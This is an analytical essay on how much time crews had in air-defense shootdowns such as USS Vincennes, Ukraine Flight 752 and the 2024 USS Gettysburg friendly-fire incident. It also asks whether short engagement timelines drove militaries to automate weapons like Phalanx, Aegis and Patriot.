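An American radar plane had followed the aircraft down the Gulf, and Stark's watch knew about it for more than ten minutes. The pilot launched the first missile from about 22 nautical miles (41 km) away. At 300 m/s, it took a little over two minutes to arrive, but the crew did not know he had fired until a lookout saw the missile seconds before it struck. They had sent their first radio challenge only at about the time of the launch, and the Phalanx gun was on standby.

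The crew had reason to be relaxed, because Iraqi jets regularly flew down the Gulf to attack tankers trading with Iran and had left American warships alone. If a hundred such flights have passed harmlessly, the chance that the next one is an attack is about 1 percent. With one pilot in the jet and 37 lives at risk on the ship, under the earlier threshold formula, shooting is justified only if the chance of an attack is above 2.6 percent. By this estimate, holding fire was reasonable until the jet turned toward the ship.

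The crew's failure to do anything else is much harder to defend. They could have challenged the pilot earlier, readied the decoys and turned the ship to give its weapons a clear view, all at almost no risk to an innocent aircraft. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the Navy's investigation, found that the rules of engagement had allowed the captain to warn the jet and to defend the ship without waiting for the first hit. He blamed the captain and his watch officers for not recognizing the threat and not being ready for it.

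### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation (1988) found that the captain had known of a possible threat for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to shoot.

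The ship's recordings show an aircraft that was climbing steadily and answering with a civilian IFF code, but the crew on watch told the captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending toward the ship and gaining speed. The military code behind the F-14 label probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield, because an operator had left his IFF query pointed there. A sailor looked for the flight in the airline timetable and missed it. One officer did suggest that the track might be an airliner.

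The captain had 3 minutes and 40 seconds, enough time for an airliner climbing at 10 m/s to gain 2,200 m. With the altitude errors assumed earlier, a crew needs only about 20 seconds to be sure that such an aircraft is climbing. But the main displays did not show whether a track was rising or falling. Someone had to read the altitude off a small screen, remember it, and compare it with the next reading while the ship was maneuvering and firing its guns.

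The crew also sent the aircraft ten radio warnings, but seven went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air transport, concluded that the pilots probably did not realize the other three were meant for them.

Fogarty considered the shortage of time important, and he also thought stress had led men who expected an attack to distort the data without knowing it. He concluded that the captain had acted prudently on the information he had, and Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed.

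The strongest argument for blaming time is that the captain had to divide those 220 seconds between the aircraft and the gunboats. If the gunboats took three quarters of his attention, he had 55 seconds left for the aircraft. David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, followed the same aircraft over the same minutes and judged it no threat. He was some miles from the gun battle and did not believe the aircraft was coming for his ship, so his calmer judgment partly supports this argument. However, even 55 seconds was enough time to read the altitude twice.

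### Ukraine International Airlines 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defenses expected retaliation. That morning, a Tor-M1 battery near Tehran fired two missiles at a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off, and all 176 people aboard died. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said three days later that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors, and had ten seconds to decide.

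The final report of Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board (2021) contradicts Hajizadeh's figure of ten seconds, at least if he meant the whole decision. Its timeline puts roughly 45 seconds between detection and the first launch, during which the operator tried to report the target to a coordination center but the message did not get through. The ten seconds might refer to the time the operator thought he had left after that. He fired again about half a minute after the first launch.

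More importantly, his orders required permission to fire. He had received none, so he should have held fire whether he had ten seconds or 45, and doing so would have protected the airliner.

According to the Iranian board, the crew had moved the battery and failed to realign it with north, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner leaving Tehran therefore appeared to be approaching from another direction. The error explains the operator's alarm, but a wrong bearing does not change a target's height, speed or rate of climb. The airliner was climbing through about 8,000 feet, which is unusual for a cruise missile near its target.

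Canada, which lost 55 citizens, had its own forensic team examine the evidence. In its 2021 report, the team found no sign that Iran had planned the shootdown and blamed the recklessness and incompetence of Iranian authorities, who had also left the airspace open to airliners. The team had no access to the operator or the battery, and the Iranian board depended on what the military told it. The 45-second figure is therefore less certain than the times from Vincennes, which come from the ship's recordings.

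### USS Gettysburg: the hours before the shot

On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 anti-aircraft missiles at two American F/A-18s in the Red Sea. Both jets were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, whose strike group the cruiser was supposed to protect. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected, and the other narrowly missed. The Navy published its investigation a year later, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command summarized it in *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025).

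The fullest timeline comes from Marine Corps Times, which uses Greenwich time, three hours behind local time. The carrier launched strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen around 5 p.m. From about 6 p.m. until just after 9, the cruiser had no Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The Houthis struck back sooner than the Navy had expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to hunt drones and missiles. This surprised the cruiser's captain, who called his superiors to voice concern.

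Gettysburg had not taken part in planning the strikes. Its watch did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). As the jets flew back, the watch in the combat information center was changing over. One of the ship's helicopters was landing at the same time, so the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage. The radar on the carrier group's early-warning plane had a fault, and the cruiser's IFF equipment malfunctioned.

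The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. Crew members also believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. They labeled the two jets "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The cruiser fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m.

The fault was probably in the aircraft in the Tornado case, but it was in the ship on Gettysburg, and the difference affects how much a missing reply means. Suppose operators think a track is equally likely to be a missile or a friendly jet, and 95 percent of friendly jets reply when all equipment works. A missing reply then raises the chance of a missile from 50 to 95 percent. But if the ship cannot display replies, neither a friendly jet nor a missile will show one, and the chance stays at 50 percent. Operators who don't know about the fault will therefore be far too confident that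 the track is a missile.

The IFF equipment had been failing intermittently for weeks, and the crew had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes several symptoms from the investigation, including outdated replies on the screen and replies that the system did not match with its tracks. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) repeats a claim that the identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average, but attributes it only to "one account" of the investigation.

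A separate network, the Cooperative Engagement Capability, combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. Before the investigation came out, Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* claimed that this network was also down that night. A working network could have helped by showing where the jets had come from, but the crew would still have had to notice and believe it, so the article goes too far in claiming that it would have removed any chance of friendly fire.

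### Seven days out of 45

Crews can make up for bad equipment if they know how the rest of the force operates. Gettysburg's crew had little chance to learn this. The ship spent seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the carrier group, and it returned to the Red Sea only three days before the shootdown. The Aviationist reports that a joint exercise before the deployment shrank from ten days to two because the Navy was short of refueling ships. One official told investigators that the group had no time to try something, see it fail and try something else.

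With more hours together, the watch could have learned which routes the carrier's jets used to return and whom to call about a doubtful track, neither of which the radar could have shown. But the days apart don't fully explain what happened, because even without joint training, someone on the cruiser could have asked the carrier whether all its aircraft were back.

### Neither reasonable nor prudent

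The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) and by most other outlets (TWZ has "responsible" instead of "reasonable"). They found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. They also criticized the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology.

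Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' finding that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". Those people failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. Soon after the shootdown, The Maritime Executive had pointed out that crews in the Red Sea have only seconds to decide whether to fire at Houthi missiles. This is true of many real attacks, but the investigators did not accept it as the explanation for the shootdown.

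Suppose the captain thought there was a 50 percent chance that the target was a missile, which could kill 37 sailors, as many as died on Stark. Holding fire would then lead to 18.5 deaths on average. Firing would lead to one on average, since a jet would have two people aboard. If he had to choose at once, he should have fired. The decision was imprudent only if he could have checked the target first and still had time to shoot. The investigators thought he could have, but press accounts of their heavily redacted report do not give the number of seconds he had.

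A captain may not have all the information that exists in his strike group. The investigators concluded that the shot was wrong given all the information available to him. They acknowledged that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had constrained him. According to TWZ, they also faulted him because he could have understood and mitigated both the equipment problems and the weaknesses of the watch.

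Accounts differ on how much the equipment mattered. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown, but later lists the IFF malfunction among the causes. The summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command mentions only training, backup and cohesion. Yet Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million to correct faults in Aegis. That spending suggests the shootdown was less purely a human failure than the summary implies.

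### The veto from above

The captain consented to the shots, but under command by negation his superiors could have overruled him. At 11:25, the carrier group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols where the screen had shown a cruise missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". According to Marine Corps Times, the battle watch captain, the officer supervising the fight for the group, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

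The investigators found that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. He had at most about a minute between the launches. If the warning took 20 seconds to reach him and his order took another 20 to reach the cruiser, he had about 20 seconds to decide, which would have been difficult but possible. The following minutes were less demanding, and a third friendly jet was at risk during them. Gettysburg tracked that jet but did not fire.

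A cease-fire order might not have worked either. TWZ reports that crew members ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Nobody seems to have made sure that an order to stop would reach the person at the console before the next launch.

### Why the second missile missed

The crew of the second jet saw the first missile explode and then saw another turn toward them. The pilot accelerated and kept a hand near the ejection handle. They watched the missile's motor burn out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. A Super Hornet is about 60 feet long, so that distance is consistent with The Aviationist's figure of 100 feet. The crew then saw the missile explode in the water.

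The Washington Times reports instead that the missile "deactivated before impact". Business Insider writes that the crew tried to outmaneuver it. A missile can still steer after its motor burns out, but each turn slows it, so the pilot's acceleration and maneuvers may have been enough to evade it. "Deactivated" could mean that someone on the ship aborted the missile, that it shut itself down, or that its motor had stopped.

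The second crew seems more likely to have survived through their flying and luck than because someone aborted the engagement. None of these accounts identifies anyone who aborted it, and the crew's description of a near miss is more detailed than the single phrase about deactivation. If someone did abort it, a human check worked at the last moment.

### Three jets over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. American officials first blamed Kuwaiti air defenses, which suggested that another missile crew had made a mistake. The Wall Street Journal then reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the jets while Iranian drones were entering the country, according to NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*. Zougla.gr's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος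 του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* notes that the newspaper relied on three people familiar with the initial findings and that Reuters could not confirm their account.

General Caine said only that the losses did not come from enemy fire. Ryan wrote in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* that officials had not confirmed the fighter's role. Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that by September the Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, was counting the three jets as friendly-fire losses. That count settles which side fired, but not who decided to fire, how long they had or what they saw.

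The distinction matters because a fighter pilot can fly closer and look at the other aircraft, which a missile crew can't do. An analyst who used the first reports as evidence about ground-based air defense would probably have used the wrong case. The table leaves out the Kuwait losses because they can't support a lesson about time without an official finding on the decision.

### Comparing the four decisions

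| Case | Time available | Information at hand | Decision | Official finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, 1987 | Over 10 min from first report of the jet; about 2 min from missile launch | Jet's position known; launch unnoticed until the last seconds | Held fire on a real attacker | Rules allowed self-defense; captain and watch did not recognize the threat or prepare |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | About 7 min from takeoff; 3 min 40 s for the captain | Recordings showed a climbing airliner; the watch reported a descending fighter | Fired at an airliner | Captain acted prudently on the information he had |
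| Flight 752, 2020 | About 45 s, not the 10 s first claimed | Wrong bearings; no answer from the coordination center | Fired at an airliner without permission | Iran: misaligned battery and breach of procedure; Canada: recklessness and incompetence, no sign of a plan |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Enough to prevent the incident, according to investigators | IFF fault unknown to the watch; other data pointed to friendly jets | Fired at two friendly jets | Decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and preventable at several levels |

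These cases show that a few minutes do not guarantee a sound decision. The captain of the Vincennes had at least fourteen times the 9 to 15 seconds that captains in the Red Sea described, yet he shot down an airliner. The Stark's crew had the most time and made the opposite mistake, failing to defend the ship against a real attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute.

They do not show that time is unimportant. One way to separate time from the other causes is to write

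chance of a correct decision = chance of finishing the check in time × chance that a finished check is correct

Extra time makes a crew more likely to finish its check, but whether the check is right depends on what the crew looks at. If a crew finishes 90 percent of its checks but gets only half of those right, it decides correctly 45 percent of the time. Unlimited time would raise this to 50 percent, while better information that made 90 percent of the finished checks correct would raise it to 81 percent. With 11 seconds against a fast sea-skimming missile, a crew may have almost no chance of finishing its check, and better information would then make little difference.

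In all three mistaken shootings, the people in charge had access to evidence against shooting. On Vincennes it was the aircraft's altitude, at Tehran the aircraft's climb and the missing permission, and on Gettysburg the knowledge of people elsewhere in the strike group. They would have needed only seconds to use this evidence, but they lacked a reason to doubt what they already believed. On Stark, the mistaken belief was that Iraqi jets did not attack American ships.

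The official findings do not consistently measure how good these decisions were. American investigators excused the captain of Vincennes, whose shot killed 290 people, but condemned the other captain, although his shots killed nobody. The circumstances differed, and the captain of Vincennes was fighting gunboats, but he also had data on his own ship that contradicted his watch team. In both cases the Navy was investigating its own officers, and investigators who know how an event ended can easily overestimate how obvious the warning signs were.

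### The vetoes nobody records

All four cases became public because something went badly wrong. When a crew correctly holds fire, usually nobody opens an inquiry. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how often the human check works.

Let *v* be the share of wrong shots that people prevent, *s* the chance that a prevented one becomes public, and *f* the chance that a wrong shot does. Then

share of successes in the public record = *sv* / (*sv* + *f*(1 − *v*))

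Suppose that people prevent 90 percent of wrong shots, that one in fifty of these successes becomes public, and that every failure does. Successes then make up only about 15 percent of the public record. If people prevented half of the wrong shots, successes would make up 2 percent. A reader who knows of a few failures and hardly any successes can't easily tell these two situations apart.

A few correct decisions are on record. Carlson judged correctly on Sides, though his ship was not in the fight. Near Karbala in 2003, one Patriot battery held fire on the second F/A-18, and the next day another ignored a screen full of false missiles. The best-known example comes from a different kind of system. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American nuclear missiles were on their way, and Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning center, reported the warning as a false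 alarm. He later explained that a real attack would have involved many more missiles.

Petrov had no interceptor to stop, and his reasoning was partly a guess, but he had a reason for doubt that did not depend on the satellites. The Patriot soldiers also had a separate reason for doubt, because they had flight data to examine or had just seen the system fail. Such a reason was missing in the mistaken shootings. This pattern is weak evidence, because people tend to record and retell the cases in which doubts proved right. Doubts can also be wrong, as they were when Stark's watch doubted that it was under attack.

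Some apparent successes had causes other than good judgment. In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly fired at an American drone, but the missiles failed to reach it because of a technical fault, Business Insider reports. The third jet near Gettysburg is harder to classify, because the ship's crew may have recognized it as friendly or may have stopped for another reason after hearing that it had hit a friendly jet.

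Navy officials said that more than 30 of the service's surface ships had taken part in the fighting and that the IFF fault was not limited to cruisers, which allows a partial comparison. Other crews probably worked with similar equipment without shooting down a friendly jet. This suggests that people or procedures on those ships often made up for the fault, unless their systems never mistook a friendly jet for a missile at a dangerous moment.

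Ships' recordings could help distinguish between these explanations. The data from Vincennes were detailed enough to reconstruct a track's altitude minute by minute. A navy could search such recordings for friendly tracks that the system or the watch had labeled hostile but nobody fired on. It could then compare the time and information available to those crews with what was available to the crews that fired.

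## Did short timelines cause militaries to hand decisions to machines?

In the Stark, Vincennes, Flight 752 and Gettysburg incidents, no weapon could fire until a person ordered it. By 1987, when an Iraqi jet attacked Stark, armed forces already had weapons that could fire without such an order. A common explanation for these weapons is that missiles had become too fast for people to respond in time.

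### The cheapest step to remove

The faster sea-skimming missile in the earlier examples left a ship 21 seconds between detection and the last useful launch. If the ship's equipment needs 10 seconds and the crew wants 15 to check the track with headquarters, the engagement takes four seconds too long. An interceptor that flew more than three times as fast would solve the problem by letting the ship launch later. The ship could also drop the check, which might require little more than a software change.

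The pressure to hand decisions to machines can grow even if the threat stays the same, because equipment gets faster with each generation and people don't. If the equipment's delay falls from 20 seconds to 5 and the operator still needs 5, the operator's share of the total delay rises from a fifth to a half. An engineer who has to save another second will probably try to cut the operator's time first.

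On this account, short timelines can lead militaries to hand decisions to machines even if nobody wants machines to kill. Each time an enemy fields a faster missile, the defenders remove whichever step is easiest to give up. After a few rounds, the operator has only a veto, and eventually too little time to use it. The defenders can also argue that they have lost little, because a check does not protect anyone if the crew cannot finish it in time.

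At first, machines took over a calculation. According to Bode and Watts, the U.S. Navy's Mark 14 gunsight of the Second World War automatically allowed for how far an aircraft would move before the shell arrived. A gunner still had to keep the aircraft in the sights. Bode and Watts think human control began to weaken later, with supersonic aircraft and more advanced missiles. In 1957, the British government proposed phasing out the fighters that defended its nuclear deterrent and replacing them with guided missiles. The plan would have removed a human check, the pilot's look at an unknown aircraft, long before Patriot had an automatic mode.

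### Anti-ship missiles and close-in guns

In 1967, Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with anti-ship missiles. Bode and Watts place the sinking in the Six-Day War, which took place in June, but Hutchison, in *This deadly gun is the Navy's last line of defense*, dates it to 21 October. NavWeaps, a naval weapons reference site, describes a "major panic" among the world's navies. They had designed their air defenses to stop piloted aircraft, and now even a small country could attack them with small, fast, low-flying missiles.

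The panic sped up work that had already begun. According to Defense Media Network, a 1965 report had called for a completely different system to replace the U.S. Navy's existing anti-aircraft missiles. The Navy also tested a short-range missile system against this kind of threat in February 1967, eight months before the sinking. Design contracts for the larger system followed in 1968, and the Navy renamed it Aegis in December 1969. FAS, an American research organization, says shortcomings in reaction time, firepower and availability led to the program. Speed was therefore one of several concerns the Navy had from the start.

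The close-in guns of the 1970s best fit the argument that short timelines led militaries to hand decisions to machines, because a ship's last layer of defense has the least time to respond. One of these guns, Phalanx, combines nine functions that separate systems usually perform, from search and threat evaluation to firing and cease-fire, according to GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, a Defense Department page.

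When systems are separate, people may have to pass a target from one to the next. Four handovers of two seconds each would take eight seconds. Phalanx has about 16 seconds between locking on to the slower missile in the earlier examples and opening fire, which would be enough time for the handovers. With the faster missile it has only about 6 seconds, too little for all four.

The number of targets is a weaker explanation for why militaries automated these guns. Each gun can shoot at only one missile at a time, so its crew never has to approve firing at dozens at once.

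According to Bode and Watts, the French Crotale became operational in 1978, the Soviet AK-630M in 1979 and the American Phalanx in 1980. Three countries, two of them enemies, fielded fast automatic weapons within about two years of one another, which suggests a common cause. The cause could be the missile threat, but it could also be the better radars and computers that all three countries had by then.

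### Many missiles at once

Rear Admiral Druggan told CSIS that the U.S. Navy created Aegis to protect aircraft carriers from large raids of Soviet anti-ship missiles, which would arrive almost simultaneously. The program's original aims included reaction time and firepower. Reaction time matters even against one missile, and Druggan says it "leads to some level of automation". Firepower matters against a raid because a ship with only a few missiles ready to launch can stop only a few attackers.

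A crew can run out of time either because each missile is fast or because there are many of them, but the remedies differ. Suppose *N* tracks appear together, each check takes *t* seconds, and the decision window is *W* seconds. If *t* is no longer than *W*, the ship needs roughly

operators = *N* × *t* / *W*

If each check takes 15 seconds, nine operators could check 36 tracks in a one-minute window. If the window is only 11 seconds, extra operators don't help, because even one check takes too long. Defenders facing a large raid can add operators, at least until the operators get in one another's way, but a window shorter than the check forces them to shorten the check or drop it.

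Much of the automation in Aegis has little to do with short engagement times. Off Lebanon in 1983, Aegis helped with thousands of air intercepts, according to NAVSEA, the Navy's engineering command. Druggan says crews also use automated rules daily for identification and to control what appears on their screens. On most days no missile is in the air, so the main benefit must be a lighter workload.

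Crews use automatic fire more sparingly. Druggan says they use Auto-Special only in certain situations, and Aegis cannot launch missiles in that mode unless the watch has set a separate switch to "firing". A sea-skimming missile could appear at almost any moment near an enemy coast, so a crew that cared only about speed would leave the mode on whenever the ship was there. The Navy wanted such a mode for its speed, but crews presumably limit its use because of the risk of a wrong shot.

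### Safeguard's software in Patriot

Safeguard, the American defense against nuclear missiles in the 1970s, was almost autonomous. Once its crew had permission to start, the computer ran most of the battle. Under the earlier assumptions, a single intercontinental missile leaves about 11 minutes for a human decision, which is plenty. But if a hundred warheads arrive together, one operator has less than seven seconds for each, so people could approve the whole battle once but could not realistically approve each interception.

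The size of the attack therefore explains much of Safeguard's automation. Time still mattered, because Safeguard also had a short-range interceptor for warheads that had already re-entered the atmosphere, with only seconds left to stop them.

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the software for automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard's. Hawley writes that Patriot got the mode because it was available and because a mostly automated system might be useful in some Cold War situations.

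The dates support him. Patriot entered service in January 1984 as an anti-aircraft weapon, and the Army only began adding a limited ability to engage ballistic missiles in 1988. Ballistic missiles later became the main reason to use automatic mode, but they don't explain why the original Patriot had it.

The software's availability is unlikely to be the only reason either. Adapting it took work, and Hawley says the need to survive a saturation attack, one large enough to overwhelm the operators, led "in a sense" to the mode. His account of the software's origin also rests on one engineer's answer. Safeguard probably made it easier to add a feature that the Army already had some reason to want. The software's origin also helps explain why it was so poorly suited to Patriot's more crowded airspace.

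New technology can also give human judgment a larger role, even in very fast weapons. Crotale is one of the systems with a response time of about six seconds. Bode and Watts quote its manufacturer, Thales, on an infrared camera upgrade that lets the operator see whether a target is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone, which Thales says radar alone can't show.

### Trust after 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to engage Scuds, Iraq's crude ballistic missiles. Hawley thinks these engagements required more automation than semi-automatic mode provided. Short timelines therefore explain the first use of automatic mode in combat fairly well.

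Short timelines explain less of what the Army did after it came home. Hawley says it was "very full of itself", became complacent and relied on automatic mode more than it should have. It then gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. Better training would not have slowed engagements, so the speed of the missiles did not require these cuts.

The 1991 Gulf War was weak evidence that automatic mode was safe. Critics disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit, and there were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. Even a record with no such accidents would have proved little, because if 7 percent of engagements hit a friendly aircraft, a run of 40 engagements without an accident would still happen about one time in 20. In 2003, two of the eleven American Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft.

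Hawley described the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper and urged Army developers to be cautious, without success. After the 2003 shootdowns, he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. One of the inquiry's technical specialists later told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in that war. The Army could therefore have kept automatic mode for ballistic missiles and still prepared its crews for the errors. Misplaced trust seems to explain its failure to do so better than short timelines do.

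### Two people instead of a dozen

A military might also automate to reduce staffing. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) quotes Dan Wald, director of AI at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, who spoke about the planned American missile shield at a symposium that August. He proposed moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" for fire control, which could reduce the number needed from a dozen to "two men in a can".

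Reducing the crew can create a shortage of time even if the missiles get no faster. If each check takes 15 seconds, twelve operators can check 48 tracks in a minute, but two can check only 8, which leaves the other 40 to the software.

Wald's remark is poor evidence of why anyone automated Phalanx or Patriot, because he works for a company that sells such systems and was talking about the future. At a closed industry event the same week, an unnamed participant gave Defense One the older reasons for automation, "a quantity challenge" and "a time challenge".

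Reducing staff looks like a minor cause of the original automation, though it could become a bigger one. About 33 sailors at a time run the land version of Aegis in Romania, compared with about 300 on a ship, but Druggan attributes the difference to the ship's other work. The sailors in Romania have no engines, helicopters or torpedoes to look after, and they don't have to feed a crew at sea. With Patriot, the cuts in training and experience came after the Army had started to trust automatic mode.

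### Different authority, same missiles

In April 2003, the Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire. This decision is the best test of the argument that short timelines determine who decides. Ballistic missiles had not become any slower, so by that argument the batteries should have kept their authority. The Air Force more likely made the change because it feared shooting down another friendly aircraft.

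A defender of the argument could reply that Iraq had stopped firing ballistic missiles by then. According to General Caine, the Patriot crews who faced real missiles at Al Udeid in 2025 made the decisions themselves. But similar restrictions were still in place in 2017, so the Air Force had accepted the risk of delay for many years.

Short timelines also did not always lead ships' crews to hand decisions to machines. Captains in the Red Sea kept the decision despite having only 9 to 15 seconds, and the Stark's crew left its automatic gun on standby. By contrast, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute but relied on the software, mainly because of the crew's training.

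Other ballistic missile defenses fit the argument better. Bode and Watts cite the developers of India's system, who said it was so automated that a person might be needed only to abort an interception. The American defense against intercontinental missiles has minutes to respond, and the authority to engage still comes from the President.

### Does the need for speed create itself?

Bode and Watts doubt that fast missiles simply left militaries no choice. They argue that the expressed "need" for faster reactions created the push toward AI "much in the way of a self-fulfilling prophecy". They are responding to Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the Missile Defense Agency, who said in 2019 that there was "no other answer" at today's speeds.

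Hawley's observations suggest how this could work. Operators who only monitor a system become less familiar with it, notice problems later and take longer to step in. If a practiced operator needs 5 seconds per track and an unpracticed one needs 8, the first can judge two tracks in an 11-second window and the second only one. The military may conclude that people are too slow and give the software more of the work, which leaves the next crew with even less practice.

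The enemy may also respond to faster defenses. Druggan describes threats that progressed from high-diving missiles to lower-flying missiles, then sea-skimmers and supersonic sea-skimmers. Whenever defenders learned to stop one missile, attackers had a reason to build a faster one. Over decades, automated defenses may thus have encouraged the threats that later justified more automation. But Druggan does not say that anyone designed a missile for this reason, and a faster missile would also be useful against a defense run entirely by hand.

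The obvious objection to calling short timelines a self-fulfilling prophecy is that defenders do not choose the speed of an attacker's missile. ARI exempts defenses against incoming munitions from its proposed minimum for this reason, calling their engagement window "a function of physics, not doctrine". A bank run is self-fulfilling because the bank might have survived if its customers had trusted it, but the missiles that sank Eilat would have been just as fast whatever the Israeli navy believed about reaction times.

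This reply is convincing for the origin of automatic defenses. Bode and Watts concede part of it themselves, since they write that the pressure to automate would be lower if people could work at machine speed. Their claim is stronger for what came later. An incoming missile's speed does not determine how well an army trains its crews, how broadly the software defines a threat, or whether automatic mode stays on after a raid. (Whether defenders can also lengthen the window itself is a separate question.)

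Short timelines explain the close-in guns well, but they explain ballistic missile defense only together with the size of the expected attacks, and they explain little of how the Army prepared its Patriot crews for 2003. If every missile had taken ten minutes to arrive, navies would probably not have built guns that fire by themselves, and a Patriot crew could have approved a shot at a single Scud without automatic mode. But an operator facing a hundred missiles at once would still have had only six seconds for each. The Army could still have reused Safeguard's software and become too trusting because of the 1991 war.

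## Are the short timelines fixed by physics or chosen?

How long a ship's crew has to decide depends partly on the incoming missile's speed, which they can't control, but people on their own side chose most of the other factors.

### Who sets each part of the window

In the earlier example, a sea-skimming missile at 850 m/s left the operator about 11 seconds. The attacker chose the missile's speed and height, and the curve of the Earth hid it until it was 27.6 km from the ship. The defender chose everything else in the calculation: an antenna 20 m above the water, a 10-second system delay, a 900 m/s interceptor, a 5 km keep-out range, and a single shot. The defender also decides where the ship sails, whether other radars send it data, and whether the captain needs permission to fire.

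The effect of the air between the radar and the missile is harder to classify as fixed by physics or chosen. Filipoff, in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4*, reports that weather and sea conditions changed the distance at which the main Aegis radar established a firm track by as much as a factor of three to four across 20 live-fire exercises. Some layers of air bend radar waves along the surface, so a ship can detect a sea-skimming missile well beyond the normal horizon. Others leave gaps in the radar's coverage. If the detection distance in the example doubled, the operator would have 44 seconds. If it halved, even an instant decision would come about 5 seconds too late.

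A captain cannot change the atmosphere, but one who measures it can move the ship, adjust the radar or send up an aircraft when conditions are bad. By 2001, the U.S. Navy had tested small sensor rockets and helicopter-borne instruments to take these measurements, and the crews liked them. Filipoff writes that these tools had still not reached the fleet when American warships came under missile attack in the Red Sea in 2016.

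The radar's condition also affects how much time the crew has. Filipoff describes a cruiser captain, James Kilby, who set his own goal for his radar's output, apparently because the Navy had not given him one. A radar's range against a given target grows with the fourth root of its power, so losing half its power reduces its range by about 16 percent. For the high-flying aircraft in the earlier table, detection at 126 km instead of 150 km would give the crew about 95 fewer seconds. The loss would matter less against a sea-skimming missile, whose detection is usually limited by the horizon rather than by power.

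Practice affects how much of the window a crew needs. Filipoff cites an admiral who said that Navy units on the American East Coast went almost 13 years, until 2016, without shooting down a supersonic target missile.

Whether a quantity is fixed also depends on when someone tries to change it. The operator can't change any of these quantities once the countdown is running, but a captain with a few hours can move the ship or change the firing rule, and a navy with ten years can buy aircraft and faster computers. Rear Admiral Druggan told CSIS that "physics get a veto on your good idea", adapting a maxim by Wayne Meyer, who led the development of Aegis. That is true of the horizon, but a navy can choose to have radar in other places besides the ship under attack.

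### One change at a time

Each row of the table changes one thing in the 11-second example. A negative number means the launch would come too late even if the operator took no time.

| Change | Time left for a person | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 s | |
| Shoot-look-shoot, with 5 s to check the first shot | −9 s | Thinking time |
| Approval from a headquarters, with 20 s for each message | −29 s | Thinking time |
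| Interceptor twice as fast | 14 s | A larger or more expensive missile |
| System delay of 5 s instead of 10 s | 16 s | New equipment, less time to confirm the track |
| Keep-out range of 2 km instead of 5 km | 18 s | More danger from wreckage |
| Antenna at 40 m instead of 20 m | 20 s | Weight high up on the ship |
| Second ship 30 km out, under the missile's path | 46 s | Another ship, exposed to attack |
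| Detection at 100 km by an elevated sensor | 96 s | Aircraft, crews and a data link |

The firing rule greatly affects how much time the crew has. Suppose the crew must see whether the first interceptor worked before launching a second. The second has to leave before the missile comes within 9.7 km, and the crew needs 5 seconds before that to check the result, so the first intercept has to happen at least 14 km from the ship. The first interceptor therefore has to leave while the missile is still 27.2 km away. The radar detects the missile at 27.6 km, which leaves half a second to launch, but the equipment alone needs ten seconds.

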